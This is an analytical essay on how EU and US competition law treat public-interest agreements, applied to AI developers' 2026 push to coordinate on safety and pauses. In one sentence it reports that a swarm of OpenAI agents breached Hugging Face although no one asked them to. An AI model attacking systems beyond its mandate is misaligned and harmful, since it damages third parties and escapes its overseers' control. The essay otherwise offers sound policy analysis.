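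### Wouters and Meca-Medina

The Court of Justice has allowed some restrictions to fall outside the ban without asking whether consumers gain. *Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch Bar rule that prevented lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule restricted competition, but held that the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers who had failed drug tests challenged the anti-doping rules. The Court rejected their challenge on the same reasoning, because fair sport requires such rules and the swimmers had not shown that these were excessive.

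*Priority Setting as A Double-Edged Sword* (Brook, 2020) explains that, under this case law, a restriction falls outside Article 101(1) if it is necessary for, and proportionate to, a legitimate public policy aim. Firms would find this test much easier to satisfy than Article 101(3), because they would not have to compensate anyone.

Both cases concerned bodies that regulate a profession or a sport. The Dutch Bar made its rule under powers from a 1952 law, and the rule could be annulled if it was against the public interest. A group of detergent makers has no such mandate, so its use of the same defence would raise a greater legitimacy problem.

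The Court set a clearer limit in its Superleague judgment of December 2023, when it held that this defence is not available for restrictions by object. The judgment follows a similar logic to one about the International Skating Union, according to a commentary published by CEPC (2024), a Spanish research centre. Firms that fix prices or limit output for a good cause must therefore normally rely on Article 101(3) and prove that users benefit. The defence may still help a green agreement if an authority has to prove harm from the agreement's effects, but the Court has not yet applied it to one between ordinary competitors.

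### How often authorities have weighed public benefits

Supporters of a broader test often point out that authorities have weighed public benefits before. Most of the evidence used to come from a few well-known cases, such as CECED. Brook collected more than 3,100 enforcement actions under Article 101 and its national equivalents, including decisions, informal opinions and court judgments from 1957 to 2017, at EU level and in France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and the UK. Brook coded them on 41 variables, according to *Non-Competition Interests in EU Antitrust Law*, Lecchi's (2023) review of Brook's book.

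One variable was the kind of benefit that firms claimed and the authority accepted. Suppose paper makers agree to combine their production and use greener methods. Cheaper paper is a direct economic benefit. If journals then become cheaper and gain readers, their advertisers receive an indirect economic benefit. Saving trees is a non-economic benefit, unless paper buyers value it themselves.

Brook's 2019 article gives these figures for the Commission:

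| Period | Cases in which firms invoked the exception | Non-economic benefits claimed | Cases in which the Commission granted it | Non-economic benefits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1977 | 78 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| 1978–1987 | 97 | 8 | 39 | 2 |
| 1988–April 2004 | 154 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| May 2004–2017 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that authorities have always balanced such interests is therefore wrong for the Commission's first two decades. This changed after the Court's *Metro* judgment of 1977, about an electronics maker that supplied only selected dealers. The Commission had exempted this distribution system for economic reasons, but the Court added that stable employment could also justify an exemption.

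Even after that, non-economic benefits were uncommon. Brook found that the Commission accepted them 12 times in 129 exemptions from 1978 to April 2004 (at most about 9%). Townley estimates that public policy was decisive in 32% of the Commission's decisions on the exception between 1993 and 2004. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Brook coded the benefits that the Commission named, while Townley judged what had really decided each case. Brook's table also leaves out cases in which the Commission mentioned such benefits only as extra support, as it did with jobs when it exempted the fibre makers.

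The drop to zero after 2004 is limited evidence of a change in policy, because the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions on any ground. But its policy had also changed. In its 1999 white paper, the Commission wrote that the exception should not allow firms to set the rules aside "because of political considerations". Brook and other scholars think the Commission feared that national authorities would use the exception to protect national interests.

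The five national authorities accepted the exception in 19 cases between 2004 and 2017. Brook classified none of the accepted benefits as clearly non-economic, though three could have been economic or non-economic. The authorities disagreed about what they were allowed to consider. When the UK authority assessed recommended fees for laying broadband cables across farmland in 2012, it considered only cost and quality, not the social value of better rural services. Two years later, the Dutch authority cleared a plan by banks to keep cash machines in rural areas where they were unprofitable.

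In 2009, France's competition authority accepted that showing films more widely could count as economic progress, but within two months it doubted that culture could justify a single price for digital books. In 2011 it said that reconciling competition with other policies was a task for the government and parliament. These reversals support the objection about competence, although unclear law may be as much to blame as the officials.

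### Balancing by not bringing a case

Brook argues that public policy continued to play a role after 2004 but became harder to see. An authority that sympathises with an agreement can decline to investigate it, give informal advice or close the case in return for promises from the companies. It then need not show that consumers gain or that the restriction is indispensable, and often need not publish its reasons. The EU courts review the Commission's choice of cases only for serious errors. The Dutch and UK promises not to act against certain green agreements work in much the same way.

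The evidence that competition authorities quietly tolerate agreements that serve the public is partly indirect. Brook's 2020 article uses about 1,700 actions by the Commission and the five national authorities, most of which do not explain why an authority left other cases alone. Brook calls these missing cases the "dark matter" of enforcement. The authorities concentrated on clear infringements such as cartels, which is consistent with such tolerance, but also with having limited staff and choosing the cases they were most likely to win. Brook considers several other explanations and rejects them, but an authority's motives for ignoring an agreement are hard to establish from the cases it did pursue.

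The Netherlands provides some direct evidence. After pressure from parliament, the economics ministry drafted a rule in 2015 that would have required the competition authority to count long-term benefits to society. The Commission objected that this was incompatible with Article 101(3), and the ministry dropped it. In December 2016 the authority announced that it would not act against sustainability agreements with broad social support if the government, citizens' representatives and businesses all favoured them. The authority thus used its enforcement priorities to tolerate agreements that the law did not clearly allow.

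### Who else could decide?

In an article for ProMarket, Brook proposes that authorities return to deciding such cases openly under Article 101 and explain how they weigh the interests. Courts could then correct their mistakes, and firms would have precedents to follow. This would make decisions more consistent, but would not answer Loozen's objection that an authority should not make them.

Exemptions could be limited to agreements that help to meet a target already set by law, as the Dutch drafts proposed for environmental damage. Elected politicians would then have chosen the goal, and the authority would judge only whether the agreement helped to reach it. But a target to halve emissions does not settle whether drivers or taxpayers should bear the cost. A target can also cancel out an agreement's benefits. Under the EU's emissions cap, most of the carbon dioxide saved by closing the Dutch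 coal plants could have been emitted elsewhere. There may also be no target yet for a new danger.

An environment ministry could give the competition authority a binding opinion on how much pollution an agreement would prevent and what that is worth. This would help make up for the authority's lack of environmental expertise, and if the ministry published its opinion, outsiders could challenge the figures. Letting the ministry decide whether the agreement should pass would be riskier, because ministries can be close to the industries they oversee. France's agriculture minister, for example, encouraged the illegal beef agreement of 2001. EU law also forbids national competition authorities from taking government instructions in individual Article 101 cases, so a binding opinion on the outcome would require a change in the law.

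In Germany, the economics minister can allow a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has prohibited if its benefits to the economy as a whole outweigh the harm to competition, or if an overriding public interest justifies it. The authority assesses competition, and the minister takes public responsibility for putting other benefits first. South Africa also separates the competition and public-interest assessments, but its competition authorities make both. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2021), they must consider a merger's effects on matters such as employment and black economic empowerment.

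An override deals with legitimacy better than the other remedies, but it invites lobbying. In 2016 the German minister allowed the supermarket chain Edeka to buy a rival, Kaiser's Tengelmann, on conditions meant to protect jobs. A court suspended the permission a few months later, partly because it doubted the minister's impartiality.

A national minister could not use such a power to excuse a breach of Article 101, because the treaty overrides national law. The nearest EU equivalent is the Commission's unused power to declare that the ban does not apply to an agreement. Commissioners are not directly elected, but the European Parliament can dismiss them as a body, which makes them more accountable than the officials who handle cases. They would still have to apply the four conditions, so they could not approve an agreement that benefited the public but gave consumers too little.

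## AI developers' request to coordinate on safety, and the replies

In 2026, AI developers asked the US government for a way to cooperate for the public good without breaking competition law, known in the US as antitrust law. European industries had sought something similar for green agreements. An AI safety agreement is an agreement among AI developers meant to reduce the dangers of their systems, for example by sharing test results.

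The most contentious kind of AI safety agreement is a coordinated pause, in which developers agree to delay the development or release of more capable models, either by slowing down or by stopping completely. Unlike sharing test results, which takes nothing away from customers, a coordinated pause makes them wait for a better product.

### Uncertainty before the summer of 2026

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading AI companies that working with rivals on safety could attract the attention of competition authorities. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current law allows, but had not at that stage asked for an exemption.

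In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies advised companies to consult the statutes and case law instead, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. On 23 February 2026, they opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines. CEI, a free-market research group, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

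There is some evidence that companies were limiting their cooperation on safety. In a joint safety evaluation in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust concerns may prevent joint work on unreleased systems. That is plausible, but a company also has commercial reasons not to show an unreleased model to its closest rival.

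In March 2026, Lawfare published a proposal for the two agencies to announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The alternative is to treat an agreement as illegal per se, whatever its justification. Per se illegality is the nearest US equivalent of a restriction by object.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House with seven cosponsors from both parties, according to the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

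The two senators described the bill's purpose differently. Banks presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). One of the threats was "distillation", in which a rival uses a model's answers to train a cheap imitation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) adds other national security risks from advanced AI. A model that escapes its developer's control might fit Schiff's description, but it has little to do with espionage.

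The bill would let companies exchange information and also coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" to deal with a defined AI security risk, according to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the Senate version. This could include a short coordinated pause while several developers fixed a weakness that hackers were exploiting in all their models.

PRIA and the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describe several limits:

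- Companies must give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action.
- They bear the burden of proof.
- They get no protection for price fixing, market sharing, boycotts or monopolisation, for bad-faith conduct, or for coordination on anything other than the covered risks.
- A court can stop conduct that harms competition or makes the security risks worse.

The burden of proof resembles the one in Article 101(3), but none of these limits requires companies to show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Customers and smaller developers can object in advance in Australia, but they would find this hard under the bill because it protects the documents that companies submit from public disclosure.

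Google, the advocacy group Encode AI and several trade associations supported the bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argued that it would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Senators also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in it earlier in the year.

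### A waiver for safety conversations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. He thought a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gave developers an extra year or two for safety research.

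Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

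The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei suggested that the US government mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. The government would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover all of the second step. It might let companies compare safety methods or discuss how a limit on progress could work, but an agreement to observe such a limit would go beyond conversation.

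A vague agreement would carry less legal risk but would probably achieve less. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. According to Lawfare, however, those details make a pause look like an agreement between direct competitors about when to bring products to market, which a court might condemn without considering the reasons for it.

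Amodei's case for coordination rests on first-mover disadvantage. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. But he also said that AI companies compete on safety, and the response to his first step supports that. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. This is a good sign for measures that require little sacrifice. Holding back a better model requires far more, so a rival's willingness to admit evaluators does not show that it would also slow down.

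Altman agreed with Amodei that they needed to slow down, but not that they needed a waiver. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law "to begin the work". The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Neither statement shows that the companies had agreed to slow down. They could have been discussing evaluators or tests, which are much easier to defend.

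### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for Northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

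Even a weak case of this kind would worry a company, because the damages could be large. To use invented figures, suppose a slowdown delays an improvement worth $5 a month to each subscriber by six months. Each subscriber loses $30. With 10 million subscribers, the total loss is $300 million, and triple damages come to $900 million.

The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They rely on press reports and on what the executives said in public:

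| Date | Public statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes a coordinated slowdown and mentions the need for a waiver | As an offer, and as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind express agreement | As acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | As evidence of intent |
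| 15 September | Lehane confirms several weeks of work with rivals | As confirmation |

Stan points out that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They have little need to, because *Professional Engineers* rules out a defence based on such concerns.

The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed, and the public statements are weak evidence of one. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", which commits him to no limit and no date. Amodei had also written that some of the coordination would need government support, so his essay reads more like a request to Washington than an offer that rivals could accept immediately. Lehane's statement helps them more because it confirms private contact. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents that show what the companies discussed.

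The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies that exist to make a profit. BEUC makes much the same complaint about green agreements. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

### Objections from Washington

On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he was troubled that the companies wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption that would let them agree on limits to AI development.

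A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down could sensibly ask for both a law and, in case none passes, an exemption allowing companies to make an agreement. But an exemption would let the companies, rather than Congress, choose the limit, and they could prefer one that suited their own release schedules. Ferguson therefore had reason to be suspicious, even without evidence of bad faith.

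President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. According to Fortune, he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why industry leaders wanted such rules. This left the companies without the alternative that critics of exemptions usually recommend, lobbying for a law.

The White House persuaded six AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Musk's company) signed an accord on AI safety practices, which the White House published on 29 September.

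In October, the administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from competitors. By the same account, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay.

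Whether a slowdown would protect the leading AI developers from competition depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders did, they would weaken their own position, because smaller rivals could catch up. If everyone had to, the leaders could keep their lead while spending less to compete. Expensive common safety standards could also protect them from smaller rivals.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks between developers until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

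### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI development for safety reasons needs special protection from antitrust law. According to its report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber chose the panel and does not say how many people took part, so the result is better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how widely they hold them.

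One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law. A third believed the companies' incentives were so poor that only regulation in advance would work.

The experts also disagreed about what guidance should permit. One objected to any approach that offsets harm to competition with safety benefits, because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out and because advocates of other social goals would soon seek the same treatment. This expert still preferred guidance to a statute, since agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily as the technology changes. At least one expert was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without clear rules.

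Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, thinks the debate over a waiver makes the law look stricter than it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing procedures allow for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

Several panel members recommended the Justice Department's business review letters, and one stressed that the department would have to reply promptly. Such a letter would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Guidance therefore helps companies that fear agency enforcement but does little for those that fear lawsuits from their own customers. The Banks and Schiff bill would offer stronger protection, but only for the security risks it covers.

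### Is there nobody to ask in Europe?

Constantin reported in September that Europe had no waiver to grant, because the EU had abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covered sustainability. This is partly right, in that AI developers cannot apply to the European Commission for a binding exemption, and a safety standard does not qualify for the soft safe harbour unless it pursues a sustainability objective.

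AI developers can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, as the port operators and carmakers did. The Commission can also declare that the ban does not apply, though it has never used this power.

The Commission's general rules on standards also apply outside sustainability. Under its 2023 guidelines, a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A voluntary method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks could meet those conditions, but a binding limit on the pace of development could not, because companies would have to comply.

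Competitors also need no agreement to take safety measures that EU law already requires. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They must test their models against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties do not limit how fast a developer may improve its models, so a coordinated pause would still need its own justification.

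### The position in December 2026

In November, Amodei moved from asking for permission to talk towards asking for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace progress. He still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier AI development.

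A law of this kind would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statutory limit do not have to agree on one. Schinkel and Treuren want companies to lobby for this kind of rule. But it would be politically difficult to pass, since the president had rejected calls for regulation only two months earlier.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which it can do without its rivals' consent. There is no sign that Congress or the agencies have granted an exemption, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November. Developers that coordinate on safety therefore have to judge for themselves what is lawful, much as European firms do under self-assessment, but without an exception like Article 101(3).

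## Could these tests screen AI safety agreements?

Legal scholars were studying how competition law applies to AI safety agreements years before developers made their request in 2026. They mostly think that rivals can, with some care, warn one another of dangers and develop tests together. A coordinated pause is much harder to defend, because it would harm customers while most of the benefit went to other people.

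### What legal scholars have concluded

Hua and Belfield (2021), in the law review article *AI & Antitrust*, applied Article 101 to fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies. They wrote before the European Commission adopted Chapter 9, so they relied on the Commission's 2011 guidelines. They thought fairly cheap precautions could greatly reduce the legal risk of most of this cooperation. They usually advised having an independent body do what rivals would otherwise do together. For example, a developer that inspects a rival's unreleased model for dangers also learns about the rival's technology. A research institute could do the inspection instead and report only the result.

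Hua and Belfield had more trouble with the "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A promise that one company makes alone is not an agreement, but if rivals reached an understanding to adopt matching promises, Article 101 could apply even if none of them ever acted on it. They also noticed that the more developers stay outside such an arrangement, the more likely it is to be lawful, but the less it does to slow the race.

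Developers would also have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, which is difficult because competition law generally assumes that rivalry leads to better products. Hua and Belfield suggest relying on cost savings instead, because these are easier to prove. That may be sound legal advice, but developers would then be defending a safety agreement on grounds that have little to do with safety.

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for coordinated pauses. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models and hold back related research. They all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead (2025) summarises it and examines it under US law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration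 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The last column of the table applies the European Commission's general rules to each version.

| Version | How it works | US law, according to Felstead | Likely position under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement | Outside the ban, unless developers signal their plans to one another |
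| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test, notify and pause | Considerable risk of being illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | May still count as a joint limit on output, though developers could argue for the rule of reason | Probably still an agreement, made through the auditor |
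| Legal requirement | A law tells developers when to pause | No violation | No liability for obeying |

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes amending the US law on joint research ventures, which currently excludes agreements that restrict output, to cover some agreements to pause. The pauses would have to respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Felstead thinks most other safety work, such as companies testing each other's models, would probably survive a US antitrust lawsuit.

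### Is AI safety a sustainability objective?

The European Commission describes sustainable development as using today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. Its open-ended list of objectives includes resilient infrastructure. Preventing an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would fit that description reasonably well. Preventing a global catastrophe would fit it better than reducing the size of cereal boxes. Stopping a rival from copying a model would not fit, because it mainly protects the developer's own business.

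The classification would give developers only limited help. It would let them use the soft safe harbour for a safety standard and help them argue that the standard is not a restriction by object. It would not exempt them from the four conditions of Article 101(3), and the safe harbour excludes agreements that limit output. Developers also could not rely on the Dutch, Austrian or UK rules, which count benefits to society only if they are environmental.

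If a binding treaty banned training any model above a stated size without outside testing, an agreement between developers to obey that rule would fall outside Article 101, even in a country that had signed the treaty but failed to enforce it. A treaty that merely committed states to "safe AI" would probably be too vague for this.

A law that compelled developers to pause, unlike encouragement, would protect them from liability. But legislation can make an agreement harder to justify, because the Commission does not consider an agreement indispensable for meeting a duty that the law already imposes on each company separately. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to test the riskiest general-purpose models, so an agreement to test them would have to set a substantially higher standard, or meet the legal one faster or more cheaply.

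### Sharing reports of threats and incidents

Suppose ten developers agree to tell one another within two days if hackers try to steal a model, users find a way around its safeguards, or it does something dangerous in testing.

Such reports need not restrict competition. The European Commission generally does not regard non-confidential technical matters, including health and safety, as commercially sensitive. A carelessly written report could still reveal a customer's name, a developer's spare computing capacity or the release date of its next model. The developers could leave out these details or have a trustee remove them.

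The Commission is also less concerned about information that is old or combined from many companies, but when an attack is in progress, developers need to know immediately and in enough detail to protect themselves. They can still reduce the legal risk by describing only the attack.

If an authority did find a restriction, the developers would have a good case under Article 101(3):

- **Benefits:** They could fix weaknesses sooner, and an authority could check this by measuring the time between a report and a fix.
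- **Indispensability:** No developer can find out alone about attacks on its rivals' systems.
- **Fair share:** Subscribers' own data and accounts become safer. They do not pay more or wait longer for a new model, so there is hardly any harm to make up for.
- **Remaining competition:** The developers still compete on price, quality and new products.

In 2015 the US Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead would like a similar exemption for risks from advanced AI.

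The main danger is to developers that cannot join. If members learn of an attack on Monday and an outsider learns of it on Friday, the outsider's customers are exposed for four more days. The Commission warns that sharing important data can shut out competitors when members make up much of the market, and cites a 2022 case about Insurance Ireland, in which the participants had 98% of the market.

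### A common test before release

Suppose the developers design a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. If each developer may skip the test or ignore the result, the agreement is an ordinary voluntary standard. It becomes more restrictive if the developers promise not to release a model that fails.

Even that promise could qualify for the soft safe harbour, since participants are allowed to bind themselves to a minimum standard. The leading developers together probably have more than 20% of the market, so to qualify, the test must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. An expensive test would also burden small developers most, as the audit did small snack makers.

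A safety test that developers can pass by making modest changes works like any other quality requirement. But if they set the threshold so high that no advanced model can pass, they have agreed to a coordinated pause, even if the agreement doesn't say so. An authority would therefore have to look at the pass rate as well as the text of the agreement.

If the developers needed an exception, they could cite a 1994 decision in which, according to Hua and Belfield, the Commission approved a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain partly because its new car glass would make driving safer. The decision shows that safety can count as a benefit. Users of a tested model would receive part of the safety benefit directly, because attackers would be less able to turn the model against them.

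A ban on release would be harder to justify as indispensable than the test itself. Hua and Belfield suggest narrower measures for dangerous research, such as sharing it only with trusted readers or removing the most dangerous passages. A developer could similarly offer a risky model to vetted customers first, or disable the capability that made it fail the test.

They also warn developers against showing one another their products before release. The practice is meant to let rivals raise safety concerns, but rivals also learn what is coming and could agree to delay it. An outside evaluator avoids both problems as long as it does not pass the information on. Using an intermediary is not enough by itself. In 2008 an EU court upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped makers of a chemical run a cartel, though it did not sell the chemical.

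The test questions may have to stay secret, because a developer could train its model to answer them. But this doesn't justify hiding how the test works, what counts as a pass or who sits on the committee that decides.

### A coordinated pause

Finally, suppose the developers agree not to release a more capable model for three months. Customers now lose something they would otherwise have had, and Article 101(1) expressly mentions agreements to limit production or technical development.

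A pause would probably be a restriction by object, even if the developers had a good purpose. The European Commission does not accept a good purpose as an argument for an agreement that disguises a limit on output or innovation. A sincere pause would not be a disguise, but it would still limit both output and innovation, and good intentions did not help the Irish beef processors at this stage.

In *Car Emissions*, companies held back cleaner technology, while AI developers would hold back technology they believed was dangerous. That difference is important, but it does not appear in the terms of the agreement, because in both cases competitors promise not to offer their customers something better. An authority needs evidence about the technology to tell the two apart.

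Avoiding a written contract may not help. The Commission warns that companies can coordinate through public statements, especially by announcing intentions in ways that are more useful to competitors than to customers. Hua and Belfield point out that in 2016 the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the rules by announcing future price increases. Several chief executives would take a similar risk if they each declared that they would wait as long as their rivals did.

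Under Article 101(3), the developers would have to explain why a company whose model fails a safety test cannot hold that model back on its own. One possible reason is that rival models share the same danger, but this would justify delaying only similar models. Another is first-mover disadvantage, but the company would need evidence of how many customers would leave and whether they would come back.

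The condition on remaining competition is easier to meet. Developers would still compete on the price and quality of their existing models, and the pause would be short.

### The cost and benefit of a three-month pause

Invented figures can illustrate how the fair-share test would apply to the pause. If 100 million subscribers each lose €5 a month because a better model arrives late, the harm over three months is €1.5 billion.

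The pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would cost €50 trillion, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The expected benefit is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability:

€50 trillion × 0.0001 = €5 billion

Subscribers are one-eightieth of the world's population, so their share of the benefit is €62.5 million. Each loses €15 and gains about 63 cents. The pause fails if the test requires full compensation for subscribers, but it passes if the test counts benefits to society as a whole.

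| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | Benefit to everyone | Subscribers' share | Full compensation | Society-wide test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | €0.5 billion | €6.25 million | Fails | Fails |
| 0.003 | €1.5 billion | €18.75 million | Fails | Breaks even |
| 0.01 | €5 billion | €62.5 million | Fails | Passes |
| 0.24 | €120 billion | €1.5 billion | Breaks even | Passes |

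The 0.24-point threshold is the same for any number of subscribers, because the €15 harm to each subscriber is 0.24% of the €6,250 that the catastrophe would cost each person. The society-wide threshold rises with the number of subscribers, because the total harm rises. With a billion subscribers, the harm would be €15 billion and the chance of catastrophe would have to fall by 0.03 points.

Full compensation is still possible, because subscribers may value other people's safety. If each subscriber would pay about €14.40 for the protection the pause gives to everyone else, this non-use value would make up the difference. That sum is small, but it would be very hard to establish by survey. People who struggle to say what an extra day of a chicken's life is worth to them will find it no easier to value a 1 in 10,000 change in risk. Their answers would probably also include the value of their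 own safety, which the calculation already includes.

The society-wide result is also uncertain. The delay may harm people who do not subscribe too, for instance if scientists would have used the better model to develop a medicine. The pause fails if those losses exceed €3.5 billion. It also fails, narrowly, if the catastrophe it helps to prevent is 25 years away, because at a discount rate of 5% a year the €5 billion is worth €1.48 billion today.

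### Who could supply the probability?

The developers bear the burden of proof, so they would have to supply the figure of 0.01 or cite someone else for it. They know their models best, but they are poor judges of this question because they may benefit from the agreement. A company whose next model is late would welcome a pause, and it could turn a failing agreement into a passing one by claiming a reduction of 0.004 points instead of 0.002.

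A report by a public authority would carry more weight. A government institute could test whether a model can carry out a certain attack. It would then have to estimate how likely someone is to try, whether other defences would fail, how much damage would follow, and what difference three months would make. It would also have to allow for developers outside the agreement, who might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. An error in any of these estimates could be larger than the 0.003 points that separate success from failure.

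The Commission could use accident statistics to judge whether new car glass would save lives, but there are no such statistics for an AI catastrophe, because one has never happened. If one AI expert estimates that a pause would reduce the danger by 0.002 points and another estimates 0.02, the benefit is €1 billion by the first estimate and €10 billion by the second, and there is no record to show which expert is the better forecaster.

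A pause might also fail the legal requirement that a collective benefit be at least likely. In a case about the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the Court of Justice accepted an approach based on whether appreciable advantages are more likely than not. If the invented figures are right, there is a 99.99% chance that the pause changes nothing. Developers could reply that the lower risk is itself the benefit, just as a smoke alarm is useful to a household that never has a fire. That seems the better view, but they would still need a credible figure for the risk.

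Authorities could more easily assess an agreement that addresses a specific danger. Suppose evaluators find a flaw in several models that lets attackers disable hospital computers. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of an attack costing €200 billion before the developers can fix the flaw, and that delaying new models for three months would cut that chance to 1%. The expected benefit is €2 billion, enough to pass a society-wide test. Experts could demonstrate the flaw, count attempted attacks and estimate the damage from earlier hospital shutdowns. The developers could delay only the affected models and end the pause once they had a fix.

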